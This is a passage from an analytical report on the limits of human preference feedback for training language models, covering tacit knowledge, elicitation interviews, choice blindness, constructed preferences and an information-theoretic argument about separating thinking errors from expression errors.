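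A comparison leaves out the reason for the choice. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) lists this as a separate problem from the one-bit ceiling, because when several features of an answer matter, a comparison is ambiguous between them. The two care-home answers differ in their manner, in whether they warn about the tenancy and in whether they propose a trial stay. The woman might or might not care about each of these, which gives eight possible combinations. A two-way answer can at best cut eight equally likely combinations to four, so a developer who sees that she clicked "A" still can't tell which of these features she cares about.

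Comparisons also don't record how strong a preference is, and this can point training in the wrong direction. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that comparisons favour systems with a high median performance over those with a high average. Suppose 100 families choose between a smooth adviser and a blunt one. For 70 of them, the smooth adviser is better by one point each. For the other 30, the blunt adviser prevents a disaster, worth ten points each. The smooth adviser wins by 70 votes to 30, although it does only 70 points of good and the blunt one does 300.

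### Knowing more than one can tell

The response format limits what a click can convey. A second argument is that people's ability to express a judgement is also limited, even when they can write whatever they like. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". Knowledge that people can't fully put into words is called tacit. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) cites Polanyi's remark to explain why experts often can't give a full account of the knowledge behind their decisions.

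Most people have recognised what they wanted without being able to describe it beforehand. Someone writing a letter of condolence may have no idea how to describe a good one, yet see at once which of three drafts to send. The woman might never have thought to ask for advice that doesn't lecture her, but she could tell that the advice she received was a lecture.

The ceiling on clicks suggests asking people for more words, but this argument doesn't, because tacit knowledge is by definition what people can't put into words. They can still act on it, for example by choosing between two drafts. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* relies on this when it proposes that language models learn experts' tacit knowledge from their responses and actions. Asking for written comments instead of clicks could therefore lose knowledge that the clicks would have captured.

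Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure how much of people's shared preferences escapes written criteria. They didn't ask anyone to rate anything. Instead they gathered 317 million judgements that people had already made on 2.8 million texts, such as which papers a conference accepted, which code changes a project adopted, which stories readers voted for and which comedy sketches made it to air. They then tried to predict these outcomes in three ways:

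- with computer programs that check something definite, such as how many software tests a code change fixes;
- with those programs plus written criteria, such as whether a paper compares its method with suitable alternatives, which a language model applied to each text;
- with a language model trained directly on the texts and the outcomes.

The trained model predicted better than the written criteria, and Spangher and colleagues call the difference the articulability gap. The criteria captured at least 85% of the shared preference in programming, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61% and 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. The gap was larger for votes by a whole community than for selections by editors or judges. People who examined the texts linked the gap to work that was novel, surprising or clearly written.

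A gap like this could mean that nobody had written the right criteria. Spangher and colleagues used four different methods to search for criteria, then estimated the value of those they had missed, using a technique that ecologists use to count animals. If nearly every animal in a new trap already carries a tag, few remain uncaught. Similarly, few criteria remain undiscovered if nearly every new proposal is already on the list. They also looked for misleading cues, such as the time of day when somebody posted a joke.

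Even so, the study doesn't claim that the gap is tacit knowledge in Polanyi's sense. That caution is justified because language models proposed the criteria after seeing the outcomes, so the study shows how much of a group's choices written criteria can capture, not how well any one person can explain their own. The gap also tended to grow with the number of people judging (a correlation of 0.46). A crowd's votes could be hard to summarize because its members voted for many different reasons, even if each voter could have explained their own.

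Spangher and colleagues found that the more weight a preference model put on written criteria, the more it lost the preferences those criteria missed, while the reverse did not happen. For developers, this is a warning about rubrics and constitutions more than about comparisons. A developer who replaces comparisons with a list of principles to escape the one-bit limit may lose information that the comparisons recorded.

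### An interview instead of a form

If people can't say what they want unprompted, somebody could ask them better questions. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 ask the questions, choosing each new one based on the person's reply to the last. They called this approach generative active task elicitation (GATE).

They tried it on three subjects. The model had to learn which online articles a person would want to read, when the person thought it was acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which strings of text the person would accept as an email address. Each of the 388 participants spent up to five minutes on one subject with one method.

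| Method | What the participant did | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Random examples | Said whether they would read articles drawn at random | 30 |
| Varied examples | Did the same for articles chosen to cover different topics | 31 |
| Written description | Wrote a paragraph about their preferences | 86 |
| GATE, invented cases | Judged cases that GPT-4 made up | 80 |
| GATE, yes-or-no questions | Answered general questions such as whether they enjoy articles about health | 80 |
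| GATE, open questions | Answered questions in their own words | 81 |

The first two methods needed a large stock of ready-made examples, so Li and colleagues used them only for the articles. Every participant then answered yes or no to a set of new cases. GPT-4 used what the participant had said or written earlier to estimate the probability of each answer. If it gave a 0.8 chance of a yes and the person said yes, it scored 0.8. Li and colleagues measured how far and how quickly this score rose above the score GPT-4 got without any information about the person.

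The interviews helped on all three subjects, although for email addresses only the invented cases gave a statistically significant gain. GATE beat the written paragraph in six of ten settings on the final score, and in seven of ten when speed also counted. Yes-or-no questions beat the paragraph on every subject, but the experiment had too few participants to confirm this for the moral question. For the articles, GATE clearly outperformed both ways of labelling examples, and open questions did especially well.

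That last result supports the view that expression is the limit. Saying yes or no to an article is much like clicking on a preferred answer. Both groups had five minutes, and GPT-4 could better predict the choices of people who were able to speak in general terms. A person can rule out thousands of articles by writing that they avoid politics, whereas turning down a single political article doesn't show what they disliked about it.

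Participants also generally found the interviews less mentally demanding than writing a paragraph, especially when they only had to judge cases or answer yes or no. Those who wrote paragraphs overestimated how much they had covered. After they saw the new cases, their average rating of their own coverage, on a scale from 1 to 7, fell from 5.3 to 3.9 for the articles and from 5.4 to 4.8 for the bread.

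Yes-or-no questions did better than free writing, even though they left less room for information. At 10 bits per second, five minutes of free writing can convey up to 3,000 bits. A series of yes-or-no answers can convey perhaps a few dozen, plus any reasons people chose to add, as some did. So something other than space limited the people writing paragraphs.

Participants may have been limited by their thinking. One wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", and later accepted an address ending in ".edu". This person may always have regarded university addresses as fine and written a clumsy rule, which would be a failure of expression, or may never have considered such addresses until one appeared. Li and colleagues lean towards the second reading, since they take such cases to mean that people may lack a clear and complete understanding of their own preferences. Participants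 also reported that the interviews raised points they hadn't thought of, more so in the bread and email address tasks than in the article task. A single interview question can help someone both think and express themselves, and GATE had no condition that did only one of these.

### Reasons, remarks and marked passages

Other researchers keep the comparison and ask people to add something to it. *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024) shows how a short remark can convey more information than a choice between two options. A user watches a robot perform one movement and says, for example, "slower". This implies that they would prefer a slower version to the one they saw, which is an ordinary comparison. Because the user could have said many other things, it also implies that going slower would probably improve the movement more than being gentler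 or keeping further from the table. The method trains on both implications. If there were 64 equally likely remarks, choosing one would convey six bits of information, compared with at most one bit for a choice between two options.

*LILO* (2025) compares feedback in ordinary language with choices between two options, in a program that searches for the option a decision maker likes best. A single message could match or beat 8 to 16 comparisons, and the advantage was largest at the start of the search. However, the experiment scored the results against a known formula for what the decision maker wanted. Someone whose wishes follow a formula has none of the trouble with tacit knowledge that Polanyi described, so the result probably overstates the advantage of language. *LILO* also acknowledges that the effort of answering a question is hard to compare with the effort of choosing between two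 options.

*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) compares types of feedback by time, which is a fairer basis. After 20 minutes of feedback, plain preferences had already produced a more capable agent than simple labels had. They made no obvious difference to the agent's safety. After 40 minutes, only the version in which people justified their preferences stood out on safety. The paper attributes this to plain preferences having no explicit way to convey a safety requirement.

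Asking annotators for more detail also adds little time. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators chose the better of two long responses and also marked the passages they disliked. This took 455 seconds on average, 9% longer than the 419 seconds for the choice alone. Annotators had to read both responses closely either way, and they already had their reasons once they had chosen. Each marked passage gave the developers an extra pair of texts to train on, so one sitting produced about ten pairs instead of one.

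Marking passages would suit the woman very well. Without needing the word "condescending", she could click "A", highlight the sentence telling her that older people have feelings, and leave the warning about the tenancy unmarked. Still, ten pairs derived from one reader's view of two responses provide less information than ten separate judgements. The low overhead also depends on how long the task already takes. If marking adds about 36 seconds whatever the task, it would lengthen a one-minute comparison by 60%.

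Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested whether written assessments add anything to a score. They used a strong language model, Claude Opus 4.1, in place of a human expert. It read short stories by a much smaller model, wrote a detailed assessment of each story and scored it out of 100. They trained a second small model to imitate the expert's grading, then trained the story-writing model on the second model's scores.

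When the imitator learned from the full assessments, the story writer achieved about 80% of the improvement that training directly on the expert's marks could produce at most, with up to 20 times fewer expert assessments. An imitator that learned only from the marks was much less robust, and the story writer soon began producing stories that this imitator rated highly but the expert didn't. The expert made the same judgements in both cases, so the difference came from how much of them the imitator received.

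Ye and Benton also had the expert's assessments condensed into a rubric, which they put in the grader's instructions. This recovered at most 35% of the difference, and rewriting the rubric later in training added little. The rubric runs used far fewer expert assessments and a different way of teaching the grader, so the figures are not a fair comparison of rubrics and full comments. They are still consistent with Spangher and colleagues' findings on the limits of written criteria. Because the expert was a language model, which outputs only text, the experiment can't show whether a person could have written such useful assessments.

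### When the narrower answer taught more

Written answers contain far more bits than clicks, but Wu and colleagues found that this did not make them far more valuable as training data. They trained versions of GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, to summarise novels. The model summarised short passages, then combined those summaries into summaries of longer stretches until it had covered the book. For the opening passages, the same group of trained labellers supplied two kinds of data. In a demonstration, a labeller read a passage and wrote a summary for the model to imitate. In a comparison, a labeller chose the better of two summaries that the model had written.

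Labellers took about 2.5 minutes to read a passage, another 4 to write a summary, and about 1.5 to make a comparison. They usually made three comparisons per passage, which spread out the reading time. In practice, a comparison took 1.8 minutes on average, including reading, while a demonstration, which meant reading the passage and writing a summary, took 6.5. The figure of about three times as long therefore applies to writing an entire summary, not to adding a comment to a choice.

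Three comparisons among three summaries give less than three bits. There are six ways to rank three summaries, and $\log_2 6$ is 2.58, or 0.86 bits per comparison. Wu and colleagues put a demonstration at "potentially thousands" of bits. That is high for these passages, because they capped summaries at 128 tokens, or roughly 500 characters. At one bit per character, a demonstration would hold about 500 bits, still nearly 600 times as much as a comparison.

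The researchers trained models with 6 billion parameters on different mixtures. The hours below follow from their average times.

| Training data | Labelling time | Quality of summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 demonstrations | about 1,080 hours | |
| 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons | about 690 hours | Comparable to 10,000 demonstrations |
| 20,000 demonstrations | about 2,170 hours | |
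| 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons | about 1,380 hours | Significantly better than 20,000 demonstrations |

In the larger experiment, Wu and colleagues in effect replaced 10,000 demonstrations, which held perhaps five million bits, with 10,000 comparisons, which held fewer than 10,000 bits. The model improved, and the labellers needed about 36% less time.

Wu and colleagues found that additional demonstrations taught the model less and less, while comparisons were much more efficient once it could already write a passable summary. This is a serious problem for the simple version of the expression case, which holds that a click must be a poor source because it is small. It doesn't show that comparisons are enough by themselves, since the model was always given thousands of demonstrations first, and at the smaller scale comparisons were only about as useful per item as demonstrations.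 The two kinds of data were also used with different training methods, so part of the gain may come from the method rather than from what the labellers conveyed.

A comparison might teach a model more than a demonstration, even though it carries much less information. Most of the 500 bits in a demonstration concern wording. A labeller who knows what a good summary should contain can still word it in many ways, and a model that copies the labeller's phrasing learns mostly about phrasing. A comparison concerns two outputs the model has just produced, so even a single bit bears on a choice the model faces. Comparing also takes less skill, and Polanyi's argument supports it here, because a labeller can recognise a better summary than they could have written in four minutes.

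Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, help to explain when this happens. They simulated people who want a robot to cross a grid of coloured squares and who like some colours more than others. A simulated person either demonstrates a whole route or chooses the better of two. The chance of choosing route A follows the Bradley–Terry formula, except that Ghosal and colleagues multiply both routes' scores by a number $\beta$, which represents how reliably the person picks the route they prefer. If A scores one point higher, a person with $\beta=3$ chooses it 95% of the time, and a person with $\beta=0.1$ only 52% of the time.

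When people were reliable, demonstrations were more informative than comparisons, because choosing one route out of all possible routes reveals a lot about a person's tastes. When people were unreliable, comparisons were more informative, even though Ghosal and colleagues gave both kinds of feedback the same $\beta$. Many routes reveal little about which colours a person likes, and someone choosing almost at random from the whole set will often pick one of these. A comparison can leave those routes out and offer two that would distinguish one set of tastes from another.

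Real people may well be less reliable at writing than at choosing, which would strengthen the effect. Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven human users, who were close to perfect at comparisons. But the researchers had deliberately made the controls for demonstrations slippery, so we can't tell from this test how the two normally compare. They also left time and effort out of their calculations. In preference data too, a larger set of possible answers helps only people who can use it well.

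### What the extra bits are about

The general objection to the expression case is that a channel's capacity sets only an upper limit on what people communicate through it. Two people with no common language will learn little from each other, even over an excellent telephone line. Likewise, a large text box lets the woman say more about her father, but she might use it to write about something else.

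Information theory has an exact way to put this. Write $\text{Ent}(Y)$ for the entropy of the feedback, which is the average number of bits it takes to record it. Then

$$\text{Ent}(Y)=I(U;Y)+\text{Ent}(Y\mid U)$$

The first term on the right is the part of the feedback that reveals something about what the person wants. The second is the part that even someone who knew exactly what the person wanted could not predict, such as word choice, mood and typing errors. The width of a response format limits only the sum of the two terms. In Wu and colleagues' demonstrations that sum was large, but the second term probably made up nearly all of it.

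Defenders of the expression case can accept all of this and still argue that clicks limit what labellers can convey. If a click carries at most one bit in total, it carries at most one bit about values. A more detailed form of feedback may waste most of its capacity, but a click always loses something when a person has more than one bit to convey. Clicks also waste some of their capacity when a labeller prefers the longer answer out of habit, because part of what they record is then about length.

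They can add that a form can be widened in ways that draw out what the person cares about, such as by asking for a highlighted sentence, a reason for a choice or a reply to a well-chosen question. In the studies of articles and of safety, such feedback gave better results in the same amount of time. Wu and colleagues' result is less damaging on this view, because it compares clicks with a form of writing that was not meant to explain anyone's preferences. Their labellers also followed shared written guidelines on coverage, accuracy and coherence, so they had little left to tell the developer except which summary was better, and one bit is enough for that. The woman has more to explain, because no guidelines cover her wishes for her father.

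The developer still has to turn the richer answers into something a reward model can use. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* agrees that language conveys a lot of information per evaluation, but says this information is hard to extract because people speak imprecisely and different cultures use words differently. For this reason, *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* keeps the click as a record of which answer the person preferred and adds the person's explanation to narrow down why they preferred it.

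The defenders' reply also assumes that the person already has more than one bit of judgement to express. Li and colleagues checked whether the interview itself had changed people's minds by comparing how often interviewed participants and paragraph writers said yes to each new case, and they saw no shift. But averages can stay the same while individuals move in opposite directions, and many participants said that the questions had raised matters new to them. If a question gave someone a new concern, their fuller answer isn't evidence that they already had that concern and couldn't express it with a click.

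## The case that values are formed in the act of answering

Many psychologists who study decisions think that people often don't have a value before someone asks about it. On this view, a person who has to choose between two answers builds a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, and a different question could have led to a different preference. The arguments that thinking or expression is the limit both depend on people having the values beforehand, because someone can fail to think of a value, or fail to express it, only if they already have it.

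In his 1995 review *The Construction of Preference*, the psychologist Paul Slovic borrows a story about three baseball umpires. The first says he calls pitches as he sees them, the second says he calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Both earlier cases in this report assume that a person's values exist before anyone asks about them, like a pitch that is good or bad before it is called. Slovic thinks decades of experiments fit the third umpire's view best.

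### Two ways to ask about a bet

In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972) ran one of these experiments on the balcony of a casino in Las Vegas. A professional dealer ran the game, and 44 people finished it at least once, playing with their own money for chips worth 5 to 25 cents. They first chose between bets in pairs. Later they saw each bet alone and named a price at which they would sell it. One pair looked like this:

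| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing |
|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 11/12, wins 12 chips | 1/12, loses 24 chips |
| Long shot | 2/12, wins 79 chips | 10/12, loses 5 chips |

On average, the two bets pay the same:

$$\tfrac{11}{12}\times 12-\tfrac{1}{12}\times 24=9,\qquad \tfrac{2}{12}\times 79-\tfrac{10}{12}\times 5=9$$

Arithmetic therefore gives no reason to prefer either bet, so the choice depends on the player's own taste for safety or for big wins. If players have such a taste before anyone asks, those who choose the safe bet should also put a higher price on it than on the other bet.

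Across ten pairs of favourable bets, players chose the safe bet 229 times, and in 185 of those cases (81%) they later put a higher price on the long shot. Of the 255 times they chose the long shot, they priced the safe bet higher only 25 times (10%). Carelessness alone would hardly produce such a lopsided pattern. Players preferred the safe bet in 47% of the pairs judging by their choices, but in only 14% judging by their prices.

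The players had no reason to bluff about their prices, because a player's price affected only whether they sold the bet, not how much they received for it. A roulette spin set the dealer's offer. If the offer was at least as high as the player's price, the player sold the bet for the amount of the offer. Otherwise, the player kept the bet and played it.

Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people who name a price start from the amount they could win, here 79 chips, and don't lower it enough. When they choose between bets, they focus more on the odds. A later experiment that Slovic describes supports this. When researchers replaced the money with prizes such as a dinner for two, so that the prize and the price were no longer both in dollars, reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

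Such reversals can lose people money. Suppose a player values the long shot at 20 chips and the safe bet at 10, yet prefers the safe bet when offered both. An experimenter can sell her the long shot for 20 chips, let her swap it for the safe bet, and buy that back for 10. She has lost 10 chips without playing either bet, and the experimenter can repeat the cycle. Slovic reports that some people kept to their answers even when this could happen to them. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott listed thirteen objections to the finding, including that the experimenters were psychologists. They designed a study to address them all and still found the reversals.

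A defender of the expression case could reply that players may have a taste that their choices reveal and pricing distorts. A bad response format would then explain everything. Lichtenstein and Slovic came close to saying so in 1972, when they wrote that such strategies can do an injustice to a person's "underlying system of values".

But choosing has distortions of its own. Slovic describes an experiment about two road-safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When people chose between them, 67% picked the programme that saved more lives. Other people saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in a number that would make the programmes equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. People who choose tend to go by the feature they consider most important, which is easy to justify, while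 people who match figures have to trade lives against money. Neither method is obviously the accurate one, and checking them against a third would only add another set of answers.

This makes it hard to say what a developer has lost. If the response format is part of what Cao calls the context, each format could have its own value target, and people could report each target perfectly. A researcher who studied one format at a time would find no loss. But a system trained on choices would favour safe bets much more often than one trained on prices.

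### Defending a choice one never made

If people build preferences as they answer, they may not hold those preferences firmly even a moment later. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) tested this with a card trick. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs, handed the participant the one they had just rejected, and asked why they had chosen it.

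Participants noticed the swap at the time in 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. The figure rose to no more than 26% when every other sign of noticing was counted, including what participants said in an interview afterwards. Those with unlimited time to choose noticed more often than those who had two or five seconds. But even with unlimited time and two dissimilar faces, participants noticed no more than 27% of the swaps at the time. Johansson and colleagues call this failure to notice "choice blindness".

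The participants explained choices they hadn't made with as much confidence, detail and feeling as the ones they had. Some mentioned features that only the substituted face had, which could not have been their reasons for choosing the other one. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as praising a woman's smile while holding a picture of a different, solemn woman, so some trace of the first decision had evidently survived. Johansson and colleagues draw no conclusion about what causes the effect.

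The effect occurs with tastes and smells as well as faces. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall et al. (2010) swapped jams and teas that participants had just tasted or smelled. Participants detected no more than a third of the swaps, and they missed at least half even with pairs as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the trick on preference labelling. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies. After four of each person's choices, Wu showed them the reply they had rejected, told them they had selected it as the better one, and asked them to justify the choice. They objected in only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 never objected.

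The swap in Wu's experiment was hard to notice, because participants saw only one reply on the page and had to remember the other. Participants who noticed the swap but didn't mention it also counted as fooled. More importantly, the swap came after the click, so the click still recorded what the person had chosen, and the experiment doesn't show that clicks are arbitrary. Developers still have reason to be careful with written justifications, since some participants praised things that appeared only in the reply they had turned down.

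Missing a swap also doesn't prove that someone had no preference, since they may have had one and forgotten which of two unfamiliar texts they picked. Their later behavior is stronger evidence. Wu cites experiments in which people's later choices followed the swapped faces, and others in which secretly reversing people's answers to a political survey shifted how they intended to vote. If that is right, people came to act on preferences that began as answers they never gave. Cao's chain leaves out this effect, because it has no arrow from the feedback back to the value target.

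### What labellers think the machine can do

Labellers' preferences can also change when the options stay the same. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare pairs of clips from a driving simulator. In both clips, the car took the same route for the same length of time and broke no laws, but it drove faster in one and more cautiously in the other. Before the comparisons, one group watched a video of the car driving well and overtaking safely, another watched a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, and a control group saw no video.

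People who had seen the crash favoured cautious driving more than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, at 0.31 on a scale from 0 (the groups' answers overlap completely) to 1 (everyone in one group is more cautious than everyone in the other). Neither group differed reliably from the control group. The analysis used 46 people per group out of 259 who took part, and only the answers they said they were extremely confident in. This is decent evidence that a video can change people's answers, but the study needs repeating with more people and fewer exclusions.

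This study is weaker evidence that people make up their values as they go. Someone who wants to arrive safely has good reason to prefer caution from a car that tends to crash. Her beliefs about the car can change while her values stay the same, which is the distinction Lang and Forré draw. The participants may have had stable values but no fixed preference between the clips.

Dandekar and colleagues also argue that a labeller ought to hold whatever beliefs would lead to the labels that produce the best system after training. They tested this with simulated labellers and an agent crossing a grid with cliffs. When the agent moved without errors, it scored an average of 7.92 after training on labels from a labeller who expected no errors. When half of its moves were random, it averaged −8.45 with labels based on the same expectation and −7.36 with labels from a labeller who expected the errors.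 A real labeller would have to guess how well a system will perform after training on labels that include their own, so their values alone don't determine which clip they should prefer.

### Preferences come last

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, accept that people construct their preferences, but they don't conclude that people have no values. They argue that preferences are the wrong place to look for values. A preference for one answer over another shows only that the person ranks it higher, not why, and without the reasons nobody can tell how the person would judge something new. The reasons involve richer ideas such as honesty, humour or health, which both describe a thing and evaluate it.

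Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision as three steps. A person first evaluates the options in several ways, for instance by how honest and how kind each one is. The person then tries to weigh these evaluations against each other, or "commensurate" them, and finally acts on the result. A preference appears only at the second step, if at all.

One example is someone who can stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may neither prefer one option nor find the two equally good. If the options were exactly equal, a slightly better salary abroad would settle the choice, but for many people it wouldn't. A form with two buttons still requires them to pick one. When a developer fits scores to many such answers, people who can't compare two options may look the same as people who find them almost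 equal.

The earlier calculation gave the woman with the ageing father fixed weights for clarity, courtesy and his chance to come home. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, she could care about all three and still have no such weights until she had to decide. If the value target is her list of concerns, information can still be lost through either limit, because she can overlook a concern or fail to express it. If the target is her overall ranking of the two answers, there may be no ranking to lose until she chooses.

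Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that developers should aim for standards suited to the system's role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected should agree on them. That may well be a better aim, but those people would still have to work out which standards they accept and put them into words, so the limits of thinking and expression would both still apply.

### What a person would decide after thinking it over

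A good reply to all of this is that the value target could be the judgement a person would reach after full deliberation, with all the facts and as much time as they needed. It doesn't matter if that judgement isn't in their head yet. In the same way, the product of 37 and 48 was 1,776 before anybody worked it out. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves favour a way of modelling decisions that links preferences to how people would act if they were "more thoughtful, reflective, and informed".

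The gambling experiments give this reply some support. Slovic reports that economists eventually eliminated preference reversals, bringing people's choices and prices into agreement, in markets where people made the same decisions repeatedly, saw the results and paid heavily for being inconsistent.

But becoming consistent doesn't show that a player has discovered a value she already held, because she can either lower her price for the long shot or start choosing it, and the penalties stop either way. Unlike the product of two numbers, a person's conclusion may depend on which consideration they think of first or who helps them think. Slovic says that patients making a difficult medical choice could arrive at quite different justifications, all equally legitimate if thought through. He also describes the philosopher Douglas MacLean's worry that a doctor who explains the options is already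 helping to construct the patient's preference. If careful deliberation can lead the same person to different judgements, full deliberation doesn't define a single target for preference data to measure.

Suppose that answering does form people's values, at least on some questions. Then deciding which values to measure, before anyone collects data, settles part of the dispute over whether thinking or expression is the limit. Imagine a labeller comparing two replies to a man whose brother wants to borrow money for the third time. Reply A is a draft of a firm refusal, and reply B suggests a smaller loan on written terms. The labeller has a minute, thinks A is better and clicks "A". Given an evening, he would have remembered how a refusal split his own family and preferred B.

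If preference data is meant to capture the rater's considered judgement, that judgement was lost in his thinking, and his click accurately recorded his mistake. But if the data is meant to capture what he acts on now, nothing was lost in his thinking, so any loss must come from what the click leaves out, such as the fact that he liked A's firmness but found the response cold.

The shift is easier to measure across many labellers. Say that half of them would prefer A after an evening's thought and half would prefer B. Take the same rates as in the earlier example of two imperfect stages: each labeller's quick verdict matches their considered one 80% of the time, and each click matches the quick verdict 90% of the time, because the form asks which reply is "more helpful" and some labellers take that to mean something other than "better". If errors are equally likely in both directions, the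 amounts in bits are:

| | Target is the considered judgement | Target is what the labeller acts on now |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the target at the start | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Lost in thinking | 0.72 | 0 |
| Lost in expression | 0.11 | 0.47 |
| Conveyed by the click | 0.17 | 0.53 |

The labellers, their verdicts and their clicks are the same in both columns. If these rates are also the best the labellers can manage, changing the target from their considered judgement to what they act on now also moves the bottleneck from thinking to expression. The cognitive capacity rises from 0.28 bits to 1 bit, while the articulation capacity stays at 0.53 bits. Cao's claim that thinking is usually the bottleneck is therefore much easier to defend if the target is the considered judgement.

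The definition also affects what a developer should pay for. If the target is the considered judgement, a form that recorded every quick verdict perfectly would raise the information in the click from 0.17 to 0.28 bits, and giving labellers an evening to think could instead raise it to 0.53 bits. If the target is the current judgement, the same form would raise the information from 0.53 to 1 bit, but an evening to think would change the target for some labellers.

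Which definition is right depends on the request. Someone who asks for a joke probably wants one they find funny now. But a person deciding whether to lend money to a brother will live with the result, so their considered judgement is the better guide to what they want from the answer. Developers who collect both kinds of comparison in one dataset could reasonably use a different target for each.

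### If people construct only some of their values

Slovic applies the idea of construction to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, not to every preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, place answers on a spectrum from stable preferences to what survey researchers call non-attitudes, which are answers from people who have no opinion but reply because someone asked. Preferences that people construct from real considerations lie in between.

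To see where actual answers fall, the researchers searched a dataset in which 100 people had rated how harmful various requests to an AI system were, from 0 to 100. They found 281 cases in which one person had rated two requests with the same meaning but different wording. The two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version.

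In a second dataset, the researchers examined 44 cases in which someone had scored the same exchange more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, including one person's scores of 10, 50 and 100 for a chatbot's reply to "Hello". They classified another 14 as constructed preferences, including a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which one person scored at 87 and 54. The answer could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the person had in mind. Because the researchers picked these 44 cases for their inconsistency, the proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general.

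Limits of thinking and limits of expression both restrict preference data when people have stable preferences, as they probably do in many comparisons, particularly where one answer is clearly better. But someone with no opinion about a greeting has no preference to work out or express, so neither more time nor a better form will help, and the developer should leave the rating out.

The answer about Kanye West is harder to classify. The rater seems to care about balance and dislike evasion, and both concerns may be stable. A developer could treat these two concerns as the target and ask about each directly instead of asking for a single score. The developer could also keep the variation. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that if someone chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, it can be reasonable to treat this as a weak preference and train on it, but only if the variation comes from weighing real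 considerations and not from the wording or order of the options.

Consistency is an imperfect test of whether a preference existed before the question was asked. A person can construct the same preference every time because the question always brings the same things to mind. The casino players might have named the same high prices for the long shots on a second evening, though nobody checked. Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the requests. But the more consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher. A person who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so a developer who keeps only consistent raters may partly be selecting strict ones.

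## Whether preference labels alone can tell the two limits apart

Suppose a developer has decided which values to measure and has collected a large table of clicks that records what each person saw and which answer they chose. In general, the developer can't tell from the clicks alone whether people went wrong in thinking or in expressing themselves. A small calculation shows why.

### Two error rates, one label

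Suppose one of two answers suits each person better, and it is equally often A or B. People reach the wrong verdict 20% of the time, and their click misreports the verdict 5% of the time. As before, a click is wrong when exactly one stage fails:

$$0.20\times0.95+0.80\times0.05=0.19+0.04=0.23$$

A click that is wrong 23% of the time carries about 0.22 bits about what the person wants. Now swap the two rates, so that thinking fails 5% of the time and expression 20%:

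$$0.05\times0.80+0.95\times0.20=0.04+0.19=0.23$$

The clicks are again wrong 23% of the time and carry 0.22 bits each, and every statistic the developer could calculate from them is the same as before. But removing every thinking error would raise the information in a click to 0.71 bits in the first case and only 0.28 bits in the second.

Many other pairs of rates fit too. If thinking fails at rate $a$, expression at rate $b$ and the click at rate $w$, then

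$$1-2w=(1-2a)(1-2b)$$

With $w=0.23$ the left side is 0.54, and any two rates that give this product fit the data. Thinking could fail 23% of the time while expression never fails, or each could fail about 13% of the time. The example also assumes the developer knows that 23% of the clicks were wrong, which they normally wouldn't. The ambiguity follows from Cao's chain, in which the learning system never receives the internal judgement.

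Asking the same person twice seems to offer a way to tell the two limits apart. If their judgement stays the same and each click has an independent 5% chance of recording the wrong preference, the two clicks will agree 90.5% of the time, falling to 68% if the chance of error is 20%. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which concerns how people want language models to use stored memories, includes a small test of this kind. Ten people repeated their judgements after three days without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons.

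If people label the same comparison twice, their answers will differ as often when expression fails 20% of the time as when they always click the option they intend but think the case through afresh each time and get it wrong 20% of the time. They might also have changed their minds. And some failures of expression would repeat, for example if a person always took "more helpful" to mean "more polite". Repeated labels can therefore separate the two limits only if a researcher already knows which errors persist.

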